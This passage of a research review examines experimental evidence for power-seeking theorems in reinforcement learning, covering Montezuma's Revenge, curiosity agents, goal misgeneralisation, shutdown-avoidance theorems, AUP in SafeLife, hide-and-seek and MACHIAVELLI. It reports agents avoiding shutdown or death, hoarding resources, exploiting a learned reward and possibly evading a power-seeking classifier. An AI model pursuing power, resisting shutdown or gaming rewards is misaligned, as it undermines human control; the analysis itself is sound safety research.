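Turner and Tadepalli apply the theory to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game. The first level has 24 rooms, and the player needs a key from the first room to get into the others. Leaving that room gives the player more options than staying.

Turner and Tadepalli first consider reward functions that assign a number to every possible screen, and an agent that maximises the reward of the screen it sees at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because there are more places, scores and combinations of items. If n times as many final screens require leaving the room as don't, at least n times as many arrangements of the rewards favour leaving as favour staying. They expect n to be very large but don't estimate it.

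Turner and Tadepalli then consider simpler reward functions, closer to ones a person might write. Each kind of item (keys, swords, torches and amulets) has a weight, and the agent's reward is the total weight of the items it holds at the end. The first room contains only a key, and the other items are in other rooms. For example, if one kind of item is worth 1 and the others are worth −1, the agent has to leave the first room when the valuable item is a sword, a torch or an amulet, so three of the four possible arrangements of these weights favour leaving. They prove that at least three times as many arrangements favour leaving as staying.

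When every weight is negative, the proof relies on an unrealistic assumption. The agent should then finish with an empty inventory, which it can do by standing still. Turner and Tadepalli assume that it picks at random among all the final screens with an empty inventory, most of which are outside the first room. A trained agent has no reason to choose this way. They also say that trained agents tend to stay in the first room when there is no reward signal.

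These results describe ideal choices. Turner and Tadepalli also discuss what real learning algorithms would do, based on the algorithms' known abilities rather than new training runs. Their first example is DQN, an influential early deep reinforcement learning algorithm that explores by occasionally acting at random. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN scored zero on this game even after 200 million frames. A score of zero means DQN never picked up the key, so it would have received no reward from items whatever their weights were. Changing the weights therefore couldn't have changed what it learned or made it leave.

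This argument applies only to a particular version of DQN and amount of training. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues trained a modified version for 50 million frames, and it reached two rooms. When they added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar screens, it reached 15. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Rainbow also did poorly when it explored by acting at random, but it consistently reached 2,500 points with various exploration bonuses. The exploration method can determine whether an agent leaves the room, even when the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

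Turner and Tadepalli next imagine an algorithm that can explore the first room and three others, where it can find a sword. They assume every item has a different positive weight. If the agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two weights would make it leave. But their list of possible endings also includes one where the agent holds both items. An agent that could find this ending would leave under any positive weights. The swap therefore matters only if the agent can find the sword but can't finish with both items.

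Their last example is Go-Explore, which solved the game by remembering the situations it had reached and returning to them before exploring further. They expect it to be highly retargetable because it can find many different combinations of items. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training Go-Explore with different item weights.

The closest thing to a check is an experiment in *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020). Agents first explored *Montezuma's Revenge* without any reward, and the researchers then used the results to plan for particular reward functions. One of these rewarded crossing a certain room. Instead of taking the shortest route, some agents went to another room for an extra key and came back to open a door. This happened in two of five runs with the researchers' own exploration method, and in all five with a well-known alternative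 called random network distillation (RND). The detour was a planning failure, although it may look like resource gathering.

A different reward can also keep a trained agent in the first room. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained an agent on a learned reward function. The agent climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the key and stayed there indefinitely. The reward function rewarded it for being in a promising position, and it could collect that reward repeatedly without going any further.

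### Whether better algorithms seek more power

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore train agents that tend to seek power. If the only reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* is for being in the starting position, any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay there. If we move the reward to the end of the game, a weak algorithm will still stay near the start, but a strong one will learn to play through the whole game. The strong algorithm is more useful because its behaviour follows the reward.

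The link between ability and retargetability is convincing, but it implies power-seeking only if most of the outcomes an agent can reach involve gaining power, and if the rewards people choose are spread across those outcomes roughly as a random rearrangement would spread them. A strong algorithm also learns to stay at the start when the reward favours that, so greater retargetability gives designers more control over the result, even as it increases the number of reward functions that lead to power.

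An agent's behavior in this game can't show whether it seeks power, because any agent must leave the first room to make much progress under the normal score. Leaving is therefore at least as much a sign of competence as of power-seeking.

### Curiosity and staying alive

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving them the game score. In each environment, a neural network predicted features of the next screen, and the agent's reward was the size of the network's error. The agent was therefore rewarded for finding situations that the network hadn't yet learned to predict.

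The researchers also stopped the software from telling the learning algorithm when a game had ended, because the way an algorithm treats that moment can itself teach an agent to survive. In *Breakout*, the player knocks out bricks by keeping a ball in play with a paddle, so an agent that earned 1 point for every step it stayed alive would get a high score. Without the signal, death only returned the agent to the start of a new game, where it could keep earning reward.

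The agents avoided dying anyway. Burda and colleagues explain that death returned the agents to screens they had already seen many times, where the prediction error was low. In *Breakout*, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated as play continues, but the familiar wall comes back when the agent runs out of lives.

An agent can lose a lot of reward by being sent back to the start. Suppose it earns 1 point of curiosity reward per step deep in a game but only 0.1 near the start, and needs 200 steps to get back to where it was. With a discount factor of 0.99, dying reduces its expected discounted reward from 100 points to about 22. It would lose nothing by dying if the early screens were just as unpredictable, and it would gain if it were stuck somewhere more predictable than the start.

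Avoiding death in this setting is therefore weak evidence for the power-seeking theorems. Unlike the player in the theorems' version of Pac-Man, the agent can reach everything again in the next game, so a sufficiently far-sighted agent loses almost no POWER by dying. Curiosity is also a single kind of reward that directly favours new situations, so exploring is the agent's goal, not a means to some unrelated goal.

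Burda and colleagues mostly measured game scores rather than survival. Curious agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used one type of learned features, and in 70% when they used a fixed random network for their features. In some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random ones. They suggest that curiosity often works because game designers reward players for reaching new things. The researchers did report episode length for two-player *Pong*, where curious agents controlled both paddles. The rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator.

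Several of the same researchers then compared two ways of treating a game over in *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced RND, which rewards an agent according to how badly one network predicts the output of another, fixed network. Agents that received only this reward found more rooms when future reward after a game over still counted than when it did not. One run found 21 rooms. The researchers argue that if a game over cuts off all future reward, an agent may become too cautious to attempt a difficult jump into a new room. An experimenter who measured survival could therefore rank these agents differently from one who counted rooms.

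Dying can be rewarding for a curious agent. In one recorded game, the RND reward often rose sharply when the agent lost a life. The researchers also warn that if the ordinary game score continues past a game over, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, deliberately die and repeat the process.

It is risky to infer from these results what the agents were trying to maximise. In *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal trained an agent with RND in a small gridworld. After 20 episodes, it earned 0.62 points under the current RND reward function, while an agent that moved at random earned 21.5. The reward function was changing faster than the agent could learn to maximise it.

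### Adding random rewards to the game score

Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal wondered whether RND helped agents mainly by disturbing their rewards, and so tried adding random rewards to the ordinary game score. They used an untrained network Φ, which gives each screen an arbitrary number. For moving from screen s to screen s′, the agent received an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The network was partly reset every five training iterations. The experiments also included a simpler variant, in which the extra reward was just Φ(s′) and the network stayed the same throughout training.

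The main experiment covered 13 games where RND was already known to do much better than PPO alone. Each method had five runs per game, lasting 50 million frames, or 100 million for *Montezuma's Revenge*. These are the average scores for some of the games:

| Game | PPO | PPO with RND | PPO with changing random rewards | PPO with a fixed random reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Venture* | 105 | 1,370 | 1,393 | 808 |
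| *Frostbite* | 1,080 | 1,740 | 2,341 | 4,455 |
| *Seaquest* | 1,464 | 1,989 | 1,752 | 1,877 |
| *Phoenix* | 8,134 | 10,906 | 8,059 | 8,316 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.1 | 2,496 | 546 | 0 |

On a scale where PPO scores 0 and RND scores 1, the changing rewards scored 0.73 across the 13 games and the fixed reward scored 0.45. Random noise unrelated to the screen scored −0.15, so the benefit depended on attaching rewards to particular situations.

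The changing rewards are nevertheless a poor substitute for the random goals in the theorems. If Φ stayed fixed, the total extra reward over an endless game would be

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the first screen, so the agent's actions can't affect it. The extra reward therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, although it can affect what the agent tries while learning. Mahankali and colleagues also point out that the resets came too soon for the agent to learn to maximise each version.

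The fixed random reward is closer to what the theorems describe, since it doesn't cancel out and the agent has all of training to respond to it. But the researchers gave it a weight of only 0.01 and kept the game score, which in many games already rewards agents for surviving and making progress. They also reported only scores, which don't show whether the agents chose branches with more options.

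Lack of computing power probably hasn't prevented a more direct test. A run of 50 million frames took about three hours on one graphics processor, and the project included about 900 Atari runs. Training 100 agents, each on its own fixed random reward and without the game score, would take about 300 hours of processor time. It would be harder to find a game with a suitable fork, where agents can easily discover both branches and can't turn back. The game-over screen would also need its own random reward, because otherwise the way the software handles death could determine the result.

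### Telling the agent which random reward applies

Mahankali, Hong and colleagues developed the idea further in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their method draws a list of random numbers, z, and combines it with features of the current screen to calculate an extra reward. The agent also receives z as an input, so a single network can learn to behave differently under different random rewards. In the Atari experiments, they drew a new z when a game ended or after 1,280 steps, and again added the random reward to the game score.

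The researchers tested their method on 57 games against PPO, RND and NoisyNet, which explores by adding noise to the network's parameters. It had the best overall performance. In *Breakout* it averaged 337 points, compared with 227 for PPO, 139 for RND and 128 for NoisyNet. In *Venture* it scored 783, more than PPO's 401 but less than RND's 969. It did badly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, scoring 79 points compared with 2,077 for PPO and 4,407 for RND.

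PPO's score in that last game is a useful check on Turner and Tadepalli's reasoning. PPO scored almost nothing in the earlier study but more than 2,000 points here, after at least twice as much training. Whether an algorithm can be redirected out of the first room therefore seems to depend on its setup and training time as well as on the algorithm itself.

The same study includes an experiment without a game score, in a 50-by-50 gridworld with four connected rooms. After 2.5 million steps, the ordinary PPO agent had mostly stayed in the starting room, while the agent with random rewards had moved widely through all four rooms. When the researchers gave a half-trained agent different values of z, it took visibly different routes.

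This is suggestive because it resembles the counting argument behind the theorems. If the rooms are about the same size and each cell is equally likely to have the highest reward, the best cell is outside the starting room for about three-quarters of reward functions, and a far-sighted agent would leave in all those cases. However, the researchers mapped where the agent went but did not count how many values of z made it leave. The agent could also turn back at any time, as in Harris's maze, so it was never at risk of losing options.

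The changing rewards could produce wide exploration on their own. In the gridworld, z changed every 128 steps, so an agent that settled in one place for each value of z would still visit many places. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) gives a similar explanation for a related method, comparing the agent's task to chasing a moving target. A cleaner test would keep each reward function fixed throughout training.

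More recent Atari studies don't do this either. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) tested a new exploration method on 18 games, some of which require quick reactions to survive, but judged the agents by their final scores. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared exploration methods on six games, also by their final scores, and cautions that the exact reasons for an agent's performance in Atari are hard to determine.

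## Trained agents in procedurally generated levels

An Atari game begins in almost the same way every time, so an agent can score well by roughly memorising a route. Procedural generation makes this much harder, because a program builds a new level for each episode, with its own layout and positions for objects and enemies. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues describe Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that work this way.

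They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels to see what happens without this variety. In most of the games, these agents became competent at the first several levels, but their performance on levels in a random sequence showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game. Agents trained on varied levels needed as many as 10,000 levels to do as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

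Good play on new levels rules out a memorised route, but it doesn't identify the agent's goal. In the Procgen game CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which is always at the far right. An agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is the end of the level behave identically in every such level, however many are tested, so an experimenter has to move the coin to tell them apart.

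Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in the game CoinRun with a coin always at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently. A later version of the paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

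### Agents that collect too many keys

Another of their experiments bears more directly on power-seeking because it involves a useful resource. The agent moves around a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it comes across, and if it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent earns reward only for opening chests.

Koch and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, which had twice as many chests as keys. They then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

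An agent that collects every key in these levels ends up with twice as many as it can use, but Koch and colleagues don't report how many surplus keys the agent collected on average, or in what share of levels it collected every key. They show the lost reward only in a chart, where the average reward is much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. Some of that drop may come from the levels themselves, because chests are harder to find when there are fewer of them.

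The detours alone should have reduced the reward only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.999, a chest that the agent opens 100 steps late keeps about 90% of its value. A large drop in reward suggests that the agent left some chests unopened, which would have happened whenever it got stuck on the inventory display.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the game as a gridworld with better experimental controls in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Their ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and their key-rich levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent can open at most 3 chests in either. They trained some agents only on key-rich levels, which shows how much reward a well-trained agent can collect there.

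They then varied the share of key-rich levels in training. Agents trained with PPO on a fixed mixture still overvalued keys unless at least about 10% of the levels were key-rich. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a smaller share may not be enough. An agent that always chases keys might play perfectly in ordinary levels and earn nothing in key-rich ones. If 1% of the training levels are key-rich, that agent still earns 99% of the best possible average reward, so training that gets only to within 1% of the optimum may never correct this behavior.

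One remedy is to train more often on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The most flexible version of this method worked even if only one level in 100,000 was key-rich to begin with, provided the researchers calculated the best score exactly. The same version did worse than ordinary training when they estimated that score from the agent's past play. The estimates were unreliable because agents rarely open many chests by luck in a key-rich level.

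### Whether the agent values keys or power

These results could mean that the agent came to value a resource for its own sake after it proved useful in training. Humans do something similar when they keep accumulating money they will never spend. If trained agents generally come to value whatever has been useful to them, they might gather resources in many settings, regardless of what their designers rewarded.

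Alternatively, the agent may have learned a crude rule, such as "go to keys, and open chests on the way". This rule worked well in training because keys were always scarce, so each key let the agent open one more chest. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned the rule because it picked up keys more often than it opened chests, which made keys easier to learn from. If the agent did learn such a rule, the results are weak evidence about power in general.

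The evidence favours the crude rule. The pictures of keys in the inventory display can't open anything, so an agent that tries to collect them is responding to how keys look rather than what they can do. Koch and colleagues found the same kind of error where no resource was involved. They trained an agent in mazes where the reward was always a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of this maze, the error also persisted until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The tendency to collect keys was therefore about as hard to remove as the tendency to go to a corner, although only keys had been useful for anything else.

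The power-seeking theorems don't predict this behaviour either, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a level has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the agent can walk around any object. It can't open more chests than it has collected keys, so, ignoring its position, it can finish with 8,100 combinations of collected keys and opened chests, only eight of which include all 10 keys. If each combination had its own random reward, a far-sighted optimal agent would collect every key for only about one reward function in 1,000. It would collect at least one key for nearly all of them, and about five on average. The agent can take some keys and still reach most of the possible endings, but not if it takes all of them.

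*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar case in a gridworld with apples, monsters and shields. A shield protects the agent from one monster, and both disappear when they collide. In longer episodes, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, which looks like stockpiling. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents, because they had had a little experience of periods with no monsters left, when shields are useless.

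A direct test would change which resource is useful. An experimenter could train agents in several games, each with a different scarce tool, and then introduce an unfamiliar tool with enough information for the agents to work out its use. Agents that valued useful tools in general would gather the new one, while agents that had learned separate rules about keys and shields would have no reason to.

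### Predicting what agents do in new situations

Koch and colleagues changed one feature of a familiar game. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, described in the opening section, covers a more drastic change, after which the agent can't return to any state it saw in training. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, at least n/(n+1) of the goals consistent with its training favour avoiding shutdown. They proved this mathematically but did not test any trained agents.

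The proof compares how often the agent collects each reward. An agent that shuts down receives the shutdown state's reward once, while an agent that goes to a state it can revisit receives that state's reward on every visit. With a high enough discount factor, the repeated visits count for more than one immediate visit. So if shutting down is better under a given reward function, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than the other state. Swapping the two rewards then makes it better to avoid shutdown.

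Paying the shutdown reward only once is a departure from the earlier theorems, which pay it at every step. The difference can be large. Suppose that the agent can move to any of three states and stay there, that γ is 0.9, and that all rewards are random and independent. Staying forever in a state is then worth ten times as much as visiting it once. The share of reward functions that favour shutdown is:

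| How the reward for shutdown works | Range of rewards | Share favouring shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at every step | 0 to 1 | 25% |
| Paid once | 0 to 1 | 0.025% |
| Paid once | −1 to 0 | 86% |

The last row violates Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that rewards are never negative. If every state gives a negative reward, the agent does best to stop after the first one. An experimenter would therefore need to know whether a trained agent treats continued operation as good or bad.

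Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and they ask for work on how likely all their assumptions are to hold.

### Whether all consistent goals are equally likely

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (June 2026), Thorstad rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal consistent with its training. In Thorstad's example, a person comes across someone's pet albino snake, unattended. The person has never been in this situation but knows that stealing is wrong, so they walk away. Thorstad argues that, under the assumption, an artificial agent would be no more likely to walk away than to steal the snake, even if it had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes. Each further option, such as using the snake to scare children, would also make the agent less likely to walk away.

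Thorstad replies that modern AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what counts as theft, and apply them to new cases. An agent that has learned to comply with shutdown requests in some situations may well comply in others. Thorstad acknowledges the related worry that agents may get too little experience of shutdown requests in training, but points out that the theorem doesn't establish this.

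The CoinRun results support Thorstad's view of how agents generalise. Krakovna and Kramar use the game as an example and mention two kinds of goal consistent with training: reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. But their formal definition puts no limit on rewards in levels the agent has never seen, so it also allows goals that would send the agent to an arbitrary spot once the coin has moved. The agents usually went to the end of the level, because they applied a pattern from training. If all these goals were equally likely, they would rarely have gone there.

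However, the same results show that an agent can apply the wrong pattern. Thorstad's objection removes the reason for expecting most agents to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't show that they will accept it. Their response may depend on what shutdown resembles in their training. An agent that has learned to avoid dying in a game might avoid shutdown as it would another death, while one whose episodes always end in success might seek it.

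Results from CoinRun also raise doubts about the assumption that an agent learns a single goal. PPO trains a policy together with a critic, a second output that estimates future reward. Koch and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of a level, whether or not the coin was there. When they let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, leaving the positions that the critic rated most highly. The policy might still be optimal for some simple goal, such as moving right, but neither the policy nor the critic had learned the intended goal, and the two were inconsistent with each other.

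### What an experiment would need to measure

To decide between these views, an experimenter would have to train many agents until they play the training levels almost perfectly, then place them in unfamiliar levels where they can either shut down or continue. The experimenter should independently vary how many long-run outcomes an agent can reach by continuing and what experience of shutdown it had in training.

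If Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions hold, the share of agents that continue should be at least half when continuing can lead to one outcome, three-quarters when it can lead to three, and 90% when it can lead to nine. If Thorstad is right, past experience of shutdown should matter much more than the number of outcomes. Agents that had learned to obey a stop signal should usually obey a new one, even when continuing can lead to nine outcomes.

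All the outcomes should lie behind a single door, so the agent always has two actions to choose from. If each outcome had its own door, an agent that chose at random would exactly match the theorem's minimum, as the random chooser does in the Pac-Man example.

The experimenter should also record where each agent ends up. Suppose a level has three equally accessible states where an agent could settle. If goals are random draws, two agents with the same training but different random seeds should settle in the same state about a third of the time. They should do so much more often if agents carry over the same features from training. To check whether an agent has a goal, the experimenter could infer a reward function from its choices in half of the new levels and test whether that function predicts its choices in the other half.

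As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains agents on many sampled reward functions in Procgen and counts how often they choose a branch with more options. The computing time required is an obstacle, but not a prohibitive one. Koch and colleagues needed about 30 hours on one graphics processor for each agent, so 200 agents would take about 6,000 hours. Procgen's easier setting takes roughly 3 hours per agent, which would reduce the total to about 600 hours.

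### Penalising changes in what an agent can achieve

SafeLife turns Conway's Game of Life into a video game with procedurally generated levels. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead, and each cell's next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. A SafeLife agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells to complete a task. It may also damage patterns of green cells, which don't affect its reward.

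*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, says that attainable utility preservation (AUP) needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Earlier tests of AUP had used gridworlds with dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions. Turner later included the work in his thesis on avoiding power-seeking.

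AUP adds a penalty to the ordinary reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × the average over auxiliary reward functions of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. The i-th auxiliary reward function represents some other goal. Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest discounted reward the agent could collect for that goal if it took action a now, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the largest it could collect if it did nothing for one step. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty.

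For example, suppose λ is 0.1 and the agent could earn 20 points for the auxiliary goal after doing nothing, but only 14 after destroying a pattern. The penalty for destroying the pattern is then 0.6 points. An action that let the agent earn 26 points instead of 20 would carry the same penalty, because the penalty depends on the size of the change and not its direction. In principle, AUP therefore discourages an agent from gaining power as well as from losing it.

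Actions that the agent can easily undo have little effect on how much reward it can obtain. If two states can each be reached from the other within k steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum discounted reward obtainable from each state differs by no more than (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. In SafeLife γ was 0.97, so the limit is 1 point for one step and about 8.75 for ten, compared with 33 if the agent cannot return.

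### The SafeLife results

Because a separate random reward for every SafeLife screen would be almost impossible to learn, Turner and colleagues let an agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, they trained a second network to estimate Q for this reward. They then trained the agent on the task with the penalty.

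The baseline agents trained with PPO on the task reward alone. The side-effect score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from what it would have been without the agent. Damaging one green pattern typically adds 4 points.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of ordinary PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells in marked areas | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
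| The same, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower than PPO's |
| The same, with cells that appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same as PPO's |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks and lowered the task reward in only one. A simpler penalty, based on how many cells differed from the start of the episode, reduced side effects more than AUP in some tasks, but its agents earned less reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, they usually earned no reward, because the grid changed regardless of what they did.

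In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on, so the results don't show whether the benefit carries over to new levels. In separate runs on the first task, they varied the number of training levels, and in some runs they generated a new level for every episode. AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO in each case, even at its worst settings, although the side effects tended to increase with the number of levels.

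It is less clear why AUP works. In SafeLife, agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one. More goals should have helped if the penalty protected the agent's ability to pursue goals in general, and they had helped in the small gridworlds. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve at once, so one goal can serve as a proxy for the rest. They also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agents learn the task, since they learned faster once the penalty began. When the researchers replaced the compressed image with a random combination of pixels, side effects fell by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells but only slightly in the others.

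### How ordinary agents change their options

The ordinary PPO agents damaged green patterns without any incentive to do so. In one simple level, an ordinary agent destroyed fragile green cells on its way to the goal, while an agent trained with AUP reached the goal and left them intact. If Turner and colleagues are right that such damage makes many goals harder to achieve, ordinary training can produce agents that give up options because their reward doesn't favor keeping them. This is nearly the opposite of power-seeking, but it is consistent with the theorems, which allow an agent to give up options that it doesn't need to maximize its own reward.

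The side-effect score doesn't show whether the ordinary agents ended up with more or less power. It counts changes to green cells, and an agent could have damaged those while gaining other abilities, for example by clearing a path. The penalty doesn't show this either, because it treats gains and losses alike. It also gives little weight to distant rewards. At γ = 0.97, a reward 100 steps away has only about 5% of its full weight, while episodes in one of the tasks lasted hundreds of steps.

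With a small change to the experiment, researchers could get the missing measurement by taking an ordinary PPO agent, calculating Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) at each step of its route for many auxiliary goals, and keeping the sign of each difference. Positive averages would mean that the agent's actions tended to increase what it could achieve, and negative averages that they tended to reduce it. This would roughly correspond to tracking POWER along a route, as Harris proposed for gridworlds, though it would depend on how well the networks had learned to estimate Q. These tests also had no off-switch like those in the gridworld experiments and no other agents whose options might be reduced, but SafeLife could include either.

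## Resources and influence in games with other characters

A SafeLife agent is the only character on its grid. When other characters want the same objects, an agent can also gain by taking an object just to keep it from them. Turner and colleagues included this behavior in their conjecture about far-sighted optimal policies. Researchers have looked for it in games too large to compute an optimal policy for, so the evidence comes from trained agents.

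### Boxes and ramps in hide-and-seek

In the best-known case, Baker and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek against each other in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*). An agent can drag an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it.

An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody earns any reward. At each step after that, the hiders earn 1 point if no seeker can see any of them and lose 1 point otherwise. The seekers' reward is the reverse. Agents also lose points for straying too far from the play area, but no reward depends on touching, moving or holding an object.

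The agents went through six stages:

1. The seekers learned to chase, and the hiders learned to run away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to drag boxes together or against walls and lock them, making a fort.
3. After about 75 million more, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the fort and climb in.
4. Soon afterwards, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.
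5. After about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers found a quirk in the simulation. They could climb a locked ramp, step onto an unlocked box and ride the box to the fort.
6. The hiders then learned to lock every box before the seekers could move.

Reaching the fourth stage took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps. Fewer stages appeared when the researchers varied the arenas less during training.

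The hiders controlled objects as a means to an end. They had no use for the ramps themselves, and the order of the stages suggests that they locked them to stop the seekers from using them. They regularly locked ramps only after the seekers had learned to climb them, and spare boxes only after the seekers had learned to ride them. If the hiders had valued objects for their own sake, they would have had no reason to wait until then.

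It is much harder to say whether the behaviour was *convergent*, meaning useful for most goals. The experiment's two main reward functions were exact opposites, and both led agents to use boxes and ramps, which is some evidence that the objects serve more than one goal. But when one team's gain is the other's loss, anything that hampers the opponent is worth doing. Harris and Suo's gridworld calculations concerned agents with *unrelated* goals, a case that hide-and-seek can't test.

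Baker and colleagues made variants of the game that included food, which come closest to a comparison across rewards. Hiders sometimes learned to trap the seekers, and in one case they ignored the food. Because the two teams were still opponents in these variants, the results provide little evidence about agents whose goals don't conflict.

A proper comparison would keep the arena and the seekers but give the hiders many different goals, such as reaching a random spot, staying close to a particular box or being seen as much as possible. The experimenter would then count how many of these goals lead the hiders to lock objects they never use. An arena without seekers would be a control, because locking a ramp there can't be a defence against anyone. If each of 200 goals needed as much training as the fourth stage did, the experiment would take about 26 billion episodes, so it would be more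 sensible to start with a smaller arena. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tried this.

### Influence in text adventures

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that uses social situations instead of physical objects. It consists of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games, in which the player reads a scene and picks one of several actions. The games contain 572,322 annotated scenes, according to *BELLS* (2024), a paper on testing safeguards for language models. Pan and colleagues had a language model label the scenes after finding it more accurate than human annotators.

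The benchmark defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world. Its labels cover four kinds of power: physical force, money, effects on other characters' well-being, and social standing. A player's power score is the total of these over a playthrough. The harm score counts scenes where the player's action makes other characters worse off, and a third score counts ethical violations such as deception, theft and killing.

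Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, reran the benchmark on ten of its 30 test games. They describe their labels as the combined judgements of several experts. For each game, they trained a separate agent for 50,000 steps using Q-learning, with the game's points as the reward. They also trained agents with what Pan and colleagues had called an artificial conscience, a text classifier that lowers the estimated value of any action it flags as immoral, harmful or power-seeking.

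These are the scores from the 2025 experiment. Points are a share of those available in each game, and the other scores are set so that a player choosing at random gets 100:

| Player | Points | Power | Harm to others | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7% | 164 | 177 | 162 |
| Trained on points, with the conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 | 106 |
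| Language model (Llama 2 7B) | 12.8% | 101 | 98 | 104 |

The agent trained on points alone scored higher than the random player on all four kinds of power, from 51% higher for money to 73% higher for physical force. The language model, a small one from 2023, barely earned more points than the random player, so its low power score may only mean that it couldn't play the games.

### Whether the games pay for influence

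A 64% increase in power may not be evidence of instrumental convergence, because the agents had only one reward function per game, which the game's author had chosen. People write such scores to entertain human players. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon-crawling game whose score rewards players for killing monsters and collecting gold. An agent that gathers gold in NetHack may therefore just be doing what the score rewards. Similarly, a player could hardly do well in stories with titles like *Battlemage*, *Undercover Agent* and *Metahuman Inc.* without influencing anybody. Mujtaba and colleagues also picked the ten games for their broad coverage of harmful acts, so their sample is not typical even of MACHIAVELLI.

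The agents with the conscience provide a rough test of whether a high score required so much influence. They kept 89% of the ordinary agents' gain in points over a random player, but only 10% of the gain in power, so most of the extra influence wasn't necessary. An agent that pursued only points still ended up with a lot of influence, presumably because the routes it found most easily involved gaining it. Both results depend on how the games' writers laid out their stories. Other writers might have put the easy points on routes that involved less influence.

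The conscience and the power score rely on the same kind of labels, so an agent can lower its score by avoiding actions that a classifier flags as power-seeking while still gaining influence in ways the classifier misses.

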